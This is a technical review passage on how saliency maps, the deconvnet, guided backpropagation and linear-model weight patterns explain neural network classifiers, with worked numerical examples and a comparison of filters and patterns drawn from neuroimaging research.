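Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether the network recognised objects themselves or relied on their surroundings. They moved a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class and the total activity of the layer-5 feature map that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. The results form maps of how much each part of the photograph matters.

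For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest feature map responded to the dog's face. Covering the face with a square reduced both the map's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". When the square left the ball visible, the network classified the image as "tennis ball".

The occlusion experiment also tested the deconvnet, since its results don't depend on a backward pass. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) therefore class occlusion as a black-box method and the deconvnet as a white-box one in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. Zeiler and Fergus found that a feature map's activity dropped strongly when the square covered the structure visible in its projection. They concluded that the projection "genuinely corresponds" to what stimulates the map, and that this validated their other projections too.

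The test supports the location of the highlighted structure, but not its details. A method that copied every edge from the right region of the photograph would also pass. Zeiler and Fergus also showed only a few selected photographs. The grey square can influence the result, because networks are sensitive to edges and the square adds four. Grün and colleagues found that its colour affects which regions appear important, and proposed patches of random pixels as an alternative.

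Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion for another experiment, on whether the network treats the same body part alike in different images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and covered the left eye in each, then the right eye, the nose and random places. For image i and layer l, they computed the change in the activations,

ε_i = x_i − x̃_i

where x_i contains the layer's activations for the original image and x̃_i those for the covered one. They kept only the signs of these changes and compared them between every pair of dogs, using the Hamming distance, which counts the entries that differ:

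Δ_l = Σ_{i≠j} H(sign(ε_i), sign(ε_j))

If covering the left eye raises and lowers the same activations in every dog, the distance is small. The published scores are averages:

| Layer | Left eye covered | Right eye covered | Nose covered | Random places covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.107 ± 0.017 |
| 7 | 0.068 ± 0.013 | 0.069 ± 0.015 | 0.069 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

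In layer 5, the changes were more consistent for eyes and noses than for random places, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network establishes some correspondence between parts. In layer 7, the difference almost vanished. They suggested that the upper layers may serve to tell breeds apart, and Zeiler added that layer 7 is fully connected and lacks the spatial layout of layer 5. That layout may also explain some of the consistency in layer 5, if the eyes were at similar positions in all five portraits. With only five dogs, the experiment is suggestive at best, and Zeiler and Fergus left it out of the conference version.

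### Text on a car

Another occlusion example is a photograph whose correct label is "car wheel". The strongest feature map in layer 5 responded to the text on the car, but the probability of "car wheel" fell most when the wheel was covered. Someone who looked only at the projection of that feature map would see lettering and might conclude that the network had recognised the car by its text.

In this case the projection correctly shows that the text excited the feature map. But layer 5 has 256 feature maps, and the class score depends on how the later layers combine them. If the score were a weighted sum, a text feature with an activation of 10 and a weight of 0.1 would add 1, while a wheel feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 2 would add 8. The deconvnet starts from an activation in layer 5 and works downwards, so it never uses the weights above that layer.

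Two other examples show the same mismatch as the car. In a photograph of an Afghan hound among several other objects, the strongest feature map responded to faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. In an ambulance example that Zeiler added, the strongest feature was the front wheel, but the output depended on many parts of the vehicle. The Pomeranian is the only one of the four published examples in which the strongest feature matches the part most important to the class.

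These examples conflict with Zeiler and Fergus's broader claim that, because the network learned to discriminate between classes, the projections implicitly show which parts of an image are discriminative. That may be true of a feature map on average, since training shaped its filters to help with classification, but it isn't true of a particular decision. The text on the car had little to do with the answer "car wheel". In the conference version, Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge a general shortcoming of their method, which is that it shows one activation and not the joint activity of a layer. Projecting all 256 feature maps one by one would not solve the problem, because the pictures would still not show which maps the later layers rely on.

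## 2013 to 2014: saliency maps and guided backpropagation

A deconvnet projection of a unit in layer 5 leaves out everything between that unit and the network's output. In December 2013, a month after Zeiler and Fergus released their paper, Simonyan and colleagues started from the class score instead and used its gradient to compute two kinds of picture. A class image shows what raises the score for a class, without reference to any photograph. A saliency map marks the pixels of one photograph to which the score is most sensitive. A year later, Springenberg and colleagues combined the gradient with the deconvnet in guided backpropagation. Its pictures were sharper than those from either method alone, but they no longer showed a true derivative.

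### Class images

The idea behind the class image comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They wanted to see what a unit in a higher layer computes. One could look through the data for the images that excite the unit most, but it is unclear how many to keep and which parts of them matter. So they treated the image itself as the unknown and searched for

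x* = arg max h(x), with |x| = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation, |x| is the length of the vector of pixel values and ρ is a fixed number. Without a limit on the length, the search could often raise the activation just by making the image more intense. The search starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation and moves the pixels a small step in that direction. It then rescales the image to the average length of the training images and repeats these steps until the activation stops rising. Training a network follows gradients in a similar way, but this search changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. Erhan and colleagues called the method activation maximisation.

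Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits or on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They ran the search for each unit from nine random starting images. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, and each pattern mainly activated the unit it was made for. For first-layer units, the result is proportional to the filter. Some of the third-layer patterns from the digit networks resembled digits. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, different starts no longer led to one best pattern. The researchers suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the images were so simple.

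Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on full photographs. Because the training had used labels, they knew in advance which output unit stood for which class. They replaced the fixed length with a penalty on large pixel values:

arg max S_c(I) − λ|I|²

S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I, |I|² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search began from an image of zeros. The network had learned from images with the average training image subtracted, so Simonyan and colleagues added that average back to the result before displaying it.

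For a linear model, the class image is a scaled copy of the weights. If the score is w·I + b, the gradient of the score minus the penalty λ‖I‖² is w − 2λI, which is zero when I = w/(2λ), so λ only changes the contrast. The image describes the function and contains no information about real photographs, except for the average image added at the end. In a deep network, the gradient of the score changes during the search, so the class image combines gradients from many different points.

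Each published class image shows several aspects of a class. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the softmax probability instead of the class score, but the results were "not visually prominent".

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a 2019 survey, warns that searching for images with high scores often produces "rubbish" images, which strongly activate a unit but look meaningless to people. According to Grün and colleagues, Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained more natural images in 2014 by penalising large pixel values more steeply and adding a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Neighbouring pixels are similar in almost all photographs, so some of the natural look comes from this second penalty rather than the network.

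Researchers still use activation maximisation in nearly its original form. According to *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), its main advantage over collecting real images is that an optimised image contains only features that help raise the unit's activation, whereas in photographs those features occur together with others that don't.

### The saliency map

For the saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of a given photograph by their influence on a class score. They began with the linear model S_c(I) = w·I + b, where they considered it obvious that the "magnitude of elements of w defines the importance" of each pixel. The score of a deep network isn't linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion replaces it with a linear function that has the same value and the same slopes at one point:

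S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

For images very close to the photograph I₀, the network behaves like a linear model whose weights w are the input gradient at I₀. If the size of a weight measures a pixel's importance in a linear model, the size of the gradient should measure it in the deep network. The argument depends on this premise about linear models, which later critics rejected because a model can need a large weight merely to cancel interference.

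The gradient comes from a single backward pass that starts at the score of the chosen class. A colour photograph has three rates per pixel, so Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values and kept the largest:

M_ij = max over colours k of |w_ijk|

If the rates for red, green and blue at one pixel are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the pixel's brightness in the map is 0.5. The map doesn't show that the large rate belonged to green, or that less green would have raised the score. Baehrens and colleagues, whom Simonyan and colleagues credit with a similar technique, had kept the signs. For the published maps, Simonyan and colleagues averaged results from ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph, because their classifier averaged its predictions the same way.

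They also described the map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, and wrote that "one can expect" these pixels to lie on the object. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the definition. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, pointed out that a derivative shows which changes would make an image look more or less like a car to the classifier, not what already makes it look like one.

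### Finding objects with saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues could test their expectation in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. For each photograph, an entry gave five labels and a box for each label (ImageNet, 2013). An answer was correct if one of the labels was right and its box overlapped the true one by more than 50%. The top-5 localisation error is the share of wrong answers.

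Simonyan and colleagues thought that a saliency map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They therefore used the map as a starting point for GraphCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its background by colour. The steps were as follows:

1. Compute the saliency map for one of the five most probable classes.
2. Take the pixels above the 95% quantile, meaning the most salient 5%, as examples of the object's colours.
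3. Take the pixels below the 30% quantile as examples of the background's colours.
4. Let GraphCut assign every pixel to the object or the background.
5. Draw a box around the largest connected region of object pixels.

The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, New York University's OverFeat network. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists only these two teams in the task. OverFeat was trained on images with boxes, while Simonyan and colleagues' network learned only from labels. Their entry also did better than the one they had submitted the year before, which had an error of 50.0% even though it learned from boxes. That earlier entry used an older image recognition method without a neural network.

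Some of the 46.4% comes from wrong labels. The network's top-5 classification error was 17.7%, so if the entry used its labels, about two thirds of the correctly labelled photographs also received a good box. This is evidence that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object. But the boxes also depended on GraphCut, which used the colours of the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues also gave no result for starting points chosen without a network, such as the middle of the photograph, where the main object often is.

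*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) later reported a less favourable result for a similar procedure on VGG-16, a newer network with a top-5 classification error of only 10.9%. The localisation error was 51.5%, so only about 54% of the correctly labelled photographs received a good box. The two tests used different images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a network that classifies more accurately doesn't necessarily have gradients that locate objects better. In the same VGG-16 test, the paper's own method, also called Grad-CAM, had an error of 46.4%. It produces a coarse map by adding up the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it.

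A saliency map that yields an accurate bounding box may still not explain the classification. Samek and colleagues note that an object's surroundings can be important evidence for a classifier. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, an accurate explanation should mark the water, but the localisation test would count that as an error.

### Comparison with the deconvnet

Simonyan and colleagues compared the deconvnet with the calculation of a gradient, one layer type at a time, and found only one difference.

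| Layer | Input gradient | Deconvnet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Convolve with the flipped filter | The same |
| Max-pooling | Send the value to the position that held the maximum | The same, using the switches |
| Rectifier | Keep the value if the forward input was positive | Keep the value if it is itself positive |

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman concluded that gradient-based visualisation generalises the deconvnet, since it can start from a unit in any layer, including the class scores, whereas Zeiler and Fergus had projected units in convolutional layers. The gradient method does cover more units, but its pictures are not a generalisation of the deconvnet's. The gradient keeps negative values at active rectifiers, which the deconvnet would drop, and drops positive values at inactive rectifiers, which the deconvnet would keep, so neither picture can be obtained by removing values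 from the other.

### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg and colleagues mainly wanted to simplify networks. They replaced max-pooling with ordinary convolutions that move two positions at a time, which shrinks the grid just as well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their best network of this kind had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.31% for a similar network of the same size that kept max-pooling. On ImageNet, a larger version gave the wrong first answer for 41.2% of the validation images. Krizhevsky and colleagues' network had an error of 40.7% but about six times as many weights.

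Without pooling there were no switches, so the deconvnet could no longer produce recognisable pictures of the higher layers. Samek and colleagues later showed this problem in a digit classifier without pooling. When they rotated a digit slightly, the deconvnet map did not adjust to the new position, because it depended only on the weights.

The ordinary gradient doesn't need switches to reflect the image, since the forward pass determines which rectifiers are active. Springenberg and colleagues therefore combined the two rectifier rules. If x is the input to a rectifier in the forward pass and R is the value that arrives from the layer above in the backward pass, the rules are:

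- Input gradient: keep R if x > 0.
- Deconvnet: keep R if R > 0.
- Guided backpropagation: keep R if x > 0 and R > 0.

Each rule sets all other values to zero. Springenberg and colleagues argued that negative values belong to neurons that lower the activation they wanted to visualise. Setting these values to zero adds a "guidance signal" from the higher layers to ordinary backpropagation. The pattern of active rectifiers replaces the switches.

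Other researchers later reinvented guided backpropagation as DeSaliNet, according to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020). That paper tried two versions of the method, one with the new rule at every rectifier and one with the rule only in the convolutional layers. Anyone reproducing a guided picture therefore needs to know which version produced it.

### A worked example of the three rules

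The three rules give different answers even in a network with only two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and three hidden units, A, B and C. The output is A + 2B − C, using the units' values after the rectifiers. The last three rows of the table show what each rule keeps during the backward pass.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Before the rectifier | 2 | −1 | 1 |
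| After the rectifier | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Output weight | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Kept by the gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Kept by the deconvnet | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Kept by guided backpropagation | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so it makes no difference here that the deconvnet starts from the activation and the gradient starts from 1. To get back to the inputs, each rule multiplies the values it kept by the units' input weights and adds up the results:

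- Gradient: 1 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (1, −1)
- Deconvnet: 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (−1, 2)
- Guided backpropagation: 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0)

Only (1, −1) is a true derivative. Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.1 raises the output from 1 to 1.1, while raising x₂ from 1 to 1.1 instead lowers the output from 1 to 0.9. A saliency map would show the two inputs as equally bright because it leaves out the sign.

The derivative holds only near this input. Once x₂ exceeds 2, unit B becomes active, and raising x₂ then raises the output. A gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

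The deconvnet's projection, (−1, 2), has the wrong sign for both inputs. Changing the inputs by a tenth of it, to 1.9 and 1.2, would lower the output from 1 to 0.7. The projection correctly describes the input weights of A and B, the units with positive output weights, but it includes B, which is inactive, and leaves out C, which is active. Because the network has no pooling, the inputs affect only the projection's overall size. With inputs of 1 and 2, for example, the output is again 1 and the projection is still (−1, 2), but the gradient changes to (−1, 1).

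Guided backpropagation gives (1, 0), which correctly shows that x₁ excites an active unit that raises the output. x₂ also affects the output, through C, but it gets a zero because C lowers the output and the rule drops that effect. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) notes more generally that both modified rules can fail to highlight inputs that contribute negatively. If C were removed from the network, guided backpropagation would give the same answer, which would then equal the true gradient.

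In this small network, running guided backpropagation a second time, starting from −1 instead of 1, recovers the missing effect. The second run gives (0, 1), the part of the input that lowers the output, and subtracting it from (1, 0) gives the gradient. This doesn't work in general with more layers, because the rule drops values at every rectifier.

The modified rules of the deconvnet and guided backpropagation can return zero for an input that raises the output. In the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), raising x from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the output by 0.1, because it lowers the rectifier's value, which is subtracted from 1. The backward value at the rectifier is −1, so both methods drop it and return zero, while the gradient is 1.

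The two methods can also give different pictures for networks that compute the same function. Suppose we replace unit C with two copies of itself, with output weights of 1 and −2. Together they still contribute −1 times C, so the output is unchanged for every input. The gradient is still (1, −1), but guided backpropagation now gives (1, 1), because it keeps the copy with the positive weight, and the deconvnet now gives (−1, 3). Sarpong and Commey list both as methods that lack implementation invariance, the property that networks with the same function receive the same explanation.

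A guided backpropagation image depends on how the network computes its function, not only on the function itself. It also doesn't measure the signal in the input, because the calculation doesn't use the way inputs vary together across a data set. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged the first limit, writing in a caption that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation "do not compute a true gradient but rather an imputed version".

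### Why sharper pictures won

Springenberg and colleagues compared the three methods on their ImageNet network. To provide the switches for the deconvnet, they replaced the network's two-position steps with max-pooling after training. They then produced visualisations for four photographs, starting from the largest activation in the last convolutional layer and, separately, in the layer just before the softmax. They found a "striking difference in image quality". Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, whereas the deconvnet failed completely without them.

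Adding pooling after training may have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so Springenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling. Guided backpropagation again produced cleaner pictures.

Springenberg and colleagues also describe the new reconstructions as "significantly more accurate", but they compared the pictures by eye and did not measure accuracy. They did not cover the highlighted regions to see whether the activation fell, as Zeiler and Fergus had done for the deconvnet, or test the method on a network whose correct explanation was known.

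Judging a visualisation by its appearance was normal at the time, because there was no agreed measure and appearance was the most readily available evidence. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues regretted that "we do not have an objective measure" for comparing their visualisations, and then favoured activation maximisation partly because it found sharper patterns. A clear outline encourages the confirmation bias that Adebayo and colleagues later warned of. Scattered dots are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the method is poor or that the network's gradient really is irregular.

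Wanting sharp images was also reasonable given the method's original purpose. Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see which parts of a photograph excite a given unit, and for that question it may be fine to leave out whatever inhibits the unit. The omission is more serious when the image has to explain why a classifier chose one class over another, since evidence against a class can decide the outcome. Guided backpropagation was also convenient because it needed only one backward pass and a small change to existing code.

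Other researchers soon treated sharpness as progress. In 2016, Grün and colleagues compared several methods on two photographs and praised guided backpropagation for the "sharpest visualizations" of the features important for classification. They also applied it to four networks and found that the more accurate ones produced more sharply focused features. This suggests that the pictures depend on the network, but they again showed results for only two photographs.

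The preference for guided backpropagation has lasted. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, credits it with "higher interpretability quality with sharper visualizations". *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025) uses it to measure how relevant each part of a heart recording is to a classifier's output.

Samek and colleagues believed in 2015 that they were the first to ask how to judge such maps objectively. Their test divides an image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranks the squares by their values in the map. It then replaces the squares with random pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and records how far the class score falls. If the map highlights the regions that most affect the classifier's output, the score should fall quickly. They applied the test to 5,040 images from each of three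 collections and replaced up to 15.7% of each image.

The deconvnet did better than saliency maps, which did worse than a random ranking on one dataset, SUN397. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of the team had helped to develop, did best. It divides the score into shares and passes them down through the network. The test did not include guided backpropagation.

These results give some support to the idea that a modified rule can locate important regions better than the true derivative. They don't show that the derivative is wrong, because replacing a square with random pixels is a large change in an arbitrary direction, while a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes in particular directions. Samek and colleagues thought that saliency maps address a slightly different problem. They also noted that the classifier used for SUN397 was trained on a different dataset, so its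 gradients there may have been unreliable.

In 2016, Selvaraju and colleagues tested guided backpropagation and the deconvnet with human viewers. They chose photographs that contained two kinds of object and used each method to draw a picture for each of the two classes. They then asked 43 online workers which of the two objects each picture depicted. The workers were right for 53.33% of the deconvnet pictures and 44.44% of the guided backpropagation ones, when guessing would be right about half the time. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the deconvnet seemed to distinguish classes better, although guided backpropagation was "more aesthetically pleasing". They still chose guided backpropagation for their own combined method, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a finer picture, because its pictures were generally less noisy.

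## 2014 to 2016: filters and patterns, a warning from brain imaging

Springenberg and colleagues could judge their pictures only by eye, because nobody knew which parts of a photograph a deep network had responded to. Brain researchers had a similar problem with much simpler models. They trained linear classifiers to recognise a mental state from recordings of brain activity, and often took the largest weights as a sign of where in the brain that state arises. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) showed that this inference can be wrong even for the best possible classifier. The paper appeared in *NeuroImage* in 2014, and two years later Kindermans and colleagues applied its argument to neural networks.

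Haufe and colleagues describe two people who might use such a model. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a brain function originates. An engineer building a system that lets paralysed patients communicate through their brain activity needs accurate estimates of their mental states, wherever the signal comes from. Classifiers suit the engineer, but a surgeon who relied on their weights might remove the wrong tissue.

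### Forward and backward models

A brain recording has many channels, such as the electrodes of an electroencephalogram (EEG) or the voxels of a scan. Each channel picks up a mixture of several sources. A forward model describes how the sources produce the data:

x = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + noise

Here x is the list of channel values, and each s is the strength of one source at that moment. Each a is the pattern of one source, which lists how strongly and with which sign that source appears in each channel.

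A backward model runs in the opposite direction and estimates one source from the data:

ŝ = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A linear image classifier is a backward model. Its class score is ŝ, and its input gradient is the weight vector w, which is the filter.

A filter has to pick up the wanted source and cancel everything else. If it only had to pick up the source, the best weights would be the source's own pattern. Cancelling the rest pulls the weights away from that pattern, towards a direction perpendicular to the strongest disturbances. A large weight may therefore mean that a channel contains the signal, or only that it helps to remove interference. The sign of a weight is also an unreliable guide to whether activity in the channel rises or falls with the mental state.

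### A large weight on an input without signal

The two-pixel case of Kindermans and colleagues can now be worked through in full. The inputs are

x = (1, 0)y + (1, 1)e

where y is the wanted quantity and e is interference unrelated to it. The first input is therefore y + e and the second is e alone. In a brain recording, e could be the heartbeat, which two electrodes pick up equally although only one of them is near the source of interest.

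The filter must let y through at full strength, so w·(1, 0) = 1, and must cancel e, so w·(1, 1) = 0. The only solution is w = (1, −1). For y = 0.5 and e = 2, the values are:

| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2.5 | 2 |
| Signal, (1, 0)y | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distractor, (1, 1)e | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 2.5 | −2 |

The model's output is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, exactly y. A saliency map would show both inputs as equally bright. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives attributions of 2.5 and −2, which add up to the correct total, 0.5. But only (0.5, 0) comes from the signal, and the remaining (2, −2) comes from the distractor. The distractor's two shares cancel in the model's sum, but a picture displays them separately, and each is four times as large in magnitude as the signal's share.

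If the distractor turns from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the filter becomes (1, −0.5). The input is now (2.5, 4), while the signal is still (0.5, 0). With a distractor of (2, 1), the filter would be (1, −2), so the second input component, which contains no signal, would get the weight larger in magnitude. If the signal's pattern instead changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) and the distractor stays at (1, 1), the filter lengthens to (2, −2) but keeps its direction. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights, and that the weights alone are not enough to find the signal.

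Haufe and colleagues give a similar example with two classes. The class averages differ only in the first channel, whose correlation with the class label is 0.83. The second channel's correlation is only 0.04. But because noise in the two channels is correlated, the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. The large weight does not mean the model was badly trained, since any other ratio of weights would separate the classes less well.

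### From filter to pattern

The remedy is to turn the backward model into a forward model. Suppose that all values are measured from their averages, and write the data as a pattern times the model's output, plus a remainder r that is uncorrelated with the output:

x = aŝ + r

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes the remainder and leaves

Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ)

Since ŝ = w·x, the left-hand side is also equal to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. It follows that

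a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

The pattern is the data covariance times the filter, divided by the variance of the output. For a model with several outputs, Haufe and colleagues prove the corresponding formula A = ΣWΣ_ŝ⁻¹, where the columns of W and A are the filters and patterns and Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. They also show that this is the only forward model that fits the backward model if the remainder must be uncorrelated with the outputs.

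In the two-input example, let y have a variance of 1 and e a variance of 4. The inputs have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the filter (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), which matches the direction of the signal. When the distractor is (1, 2), the variances are 5 and 16 and the covariance is 8. The filter (1, −0.5) then gives (5 − 4, 8 − 8), which is again (1, 0).

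The formula recovers the true pattern only if the model has removed the interference. For example, applying the filter (1, −0.5) to the original data, where the distractor is (1, 1), gives an output of y + 0.5e. The formula then gives the pattern (1.5, 1), which wrongly includes the second input. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking how accurately a model predicts its target before interpreting its pattern.

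Each entry of the pattern depends only on how one channel varies with the output. For an ordinary least-squares fit to a single target, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the target, which a researcher could compute without training a model. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that such a model improves the prediction but adds nothing to the interpretation. For linear discriminant analysis, the classifier in their two-class example, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class averages. Baehrens and colleagues' Parzen method gave much the same result when its bumps were very wide. In both cases the picture describes the data, and a researcher who wants to know how the classifier combines its inputs still needs the weights.

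### Noise without structure

Filters and patterns point in the same direction when each input has independent random noise of equal strength. No choice of weights can subtract such noise. A model can only average it out, and it does best by giving more weight to the inputs where the signal is stronger. If the pattern is (1, 2), for example, the best weights are also in the ratio 1 to 2. Kindermans and colleagues note that such noise shrinks the weights, and that without a structured distractor, the smallest weight vector that passes the signal at full strength points in the signal's direction.

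Haufe and colleagues say that weights can be read directly if the channels are uncorrelated. Strictly, the noise must also be equally strong in every channel. If its variance were 1 in the first channel and 4 in the second, the best weights for the pattern (1, 2) would be in the ratio 1 to 0.5. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states that the weights and the pattern point in the same direction only if the covariance is isotropic, meaning the same in every direction. Photographs are far from meeting this condition, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

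### Simulated and real recordings

Haufe and colleagues measured how far weights can mislead by simulating recordings with 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor appeared in the upper right corner and also in the upper left, where it overlapped with the signal. The data were 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise. They generated 100 data sets of 1,000 samples each, trained several versions of a linear classifier and compared the results with the true pattern of the signal.

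| What they compared with the true pattern | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Weights, no regularisation | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty that favours few non-zero weights | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on large weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the class label | 0.87 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |

All the filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. These weights were so consistent across data sets that they would have been statistically significant. Regularisation, which penalises complicated sets of weights, improved the match but did not remove the problem. In the two-input example, a model with only one non-zero weight would look simpler but could not cancel e. The covariance of each channel with the label did as well as the computed patterns, as the theory predicts.

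The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, but physics provides a check for EEG, because a small active area of the brain produces a smooth distribution of voltage across the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from five minutes of EEG of a person resting with closed eyes in a parked car. A single source in the brain could reproduce each pattern with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, and the sources' locations agreed with earlier research. For the filters, the best correlations were only 0.27 to 0.56.

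Patterns are also more stable than raw weights. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, used brain scans of 5,260 children to predict 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health. They repeatedly split the children into two halves and trained a model on each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the patterns from the two halves averaged 0.75 for cognition, 0.57 for personality and 0.53 for mental health. The raw weights were unreliable even with 2,600 children in each half. Chen and colleagues also show mathematically that this kind of agreement is necessary for a correct map but doesn't guarantee one.

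Many brain researchers now apply the formula routinely. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* uses a version from a standard software package. *Shared and unique brain network features* justifies the step with a version of the two-input example in which the interference is the person's movement in the scanner. *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026) extends the calculation to neural networks that learn filters across sensors and filters across time together. In these networks, each kind of filter affects the other's pattern.

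### How common are the false positives?

Haufe and colleagues chose examples with a weak signal and a strong distractor to expose the problem. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, asked how often large weights fall on channels without signal under more varied conditions. Their background data was a five-minute electrocorticography recording, made with electrodes placed inside the skull, of one epilepsy patient at rest, with 38 usable channels. They cut the recording into short trials and randomly assigned these to two imaginary conditions, A and B. They then added an artificial signal to 2 to 38 of the channels in the A trials, with a strength of 1 to 8 times the background variation.

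They then trained two kinds of linear classifier, a support vector machine and a method that favours using few channels, to tell A from B. Both gave false positives when the signal was weak but not when it was strong. False positives rarely appeared among the ten highest-ranked channels, especially if the signal was strong and spread over many channels. The support vector machine's channel weights had an average similarity of 0.84 to the true signal, where 1 means identical in direction. Even testing each channel separately, which researchers often treat as the ground truth, produced some false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda concluded that weights can sometimes stand in for the signal, but that it is hard to know whether they do in a given data set.

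The study shows that the extreme examples are not typical of every recording. But its most reassuring results are for signals in many channels, which leave few channels where a false positive could occur. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda estimate that in real recordings of this kind, only 2 to 20% of channels typically respond to a particular condition. They also used the background activity of a single patient and did not vary how it was correlated between channels. That correlation makes a filter differ from its pattern, so the study provides little evidence about data with a strong shared distractor.

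### What the weights are good for

A weight on a channel without signal misleads only someone who is looking for the signal. If the second electrode in the example failed and returned zero, the output would jump from 0.5 to 2.5. The filter shows that the model depends on this electrode, but the pattern doesn't. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, and papers such as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) have since treated it as a general problem for explanation methods.

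Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, argued that these inputs are useful. They proposed saying that the inputs provide "brain state context" instead of calling them confounds, and argued that comparing forward and backward models can reveal more than either alone. If a channel varies with a stimulus but does not help identify the stimulus once the other channels are known, the stimulus must affect that channel only through the others. They applied this reasoning to EEG recordings of 18 men preparing to reach for a target, and argued that some higher brain areas responded to the instruction only through other areas.

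Weichwald and colleagues also described limits on what a pattern can prove. If an experimenter chooses the stimuli at random, any channel that varies with the stimulus must be affected by it. But if brain activity comes before a person's response, a channel that varies with the response may either help cause it or only share a cause with it, and the pattern looks the same in both cases.

The difference between filter and pattern also matters when changing a model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* considers how to erase a concept from a network's internal activations, and argues that removing the filter's direction removes only what one detector reads. This holds in the two-input example, where removing the component along the filter (1, −1) turns the inputs into (0.5y + e, 0.5y + e), which still contain y. Removing the component along the pattern (1, 0)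 leaves (0, e), which no longer contains y.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The warning from linear classifiers also applied to researchers who explained neural networks with gradients, though some had already moved to attributions. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method that later came first in Samek and colleagues' test, which replaced squares of an image with random pixels. The method takes the class score as the relevance of the output. It then divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed into it, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the pixels. The total should stay the same in every layer.

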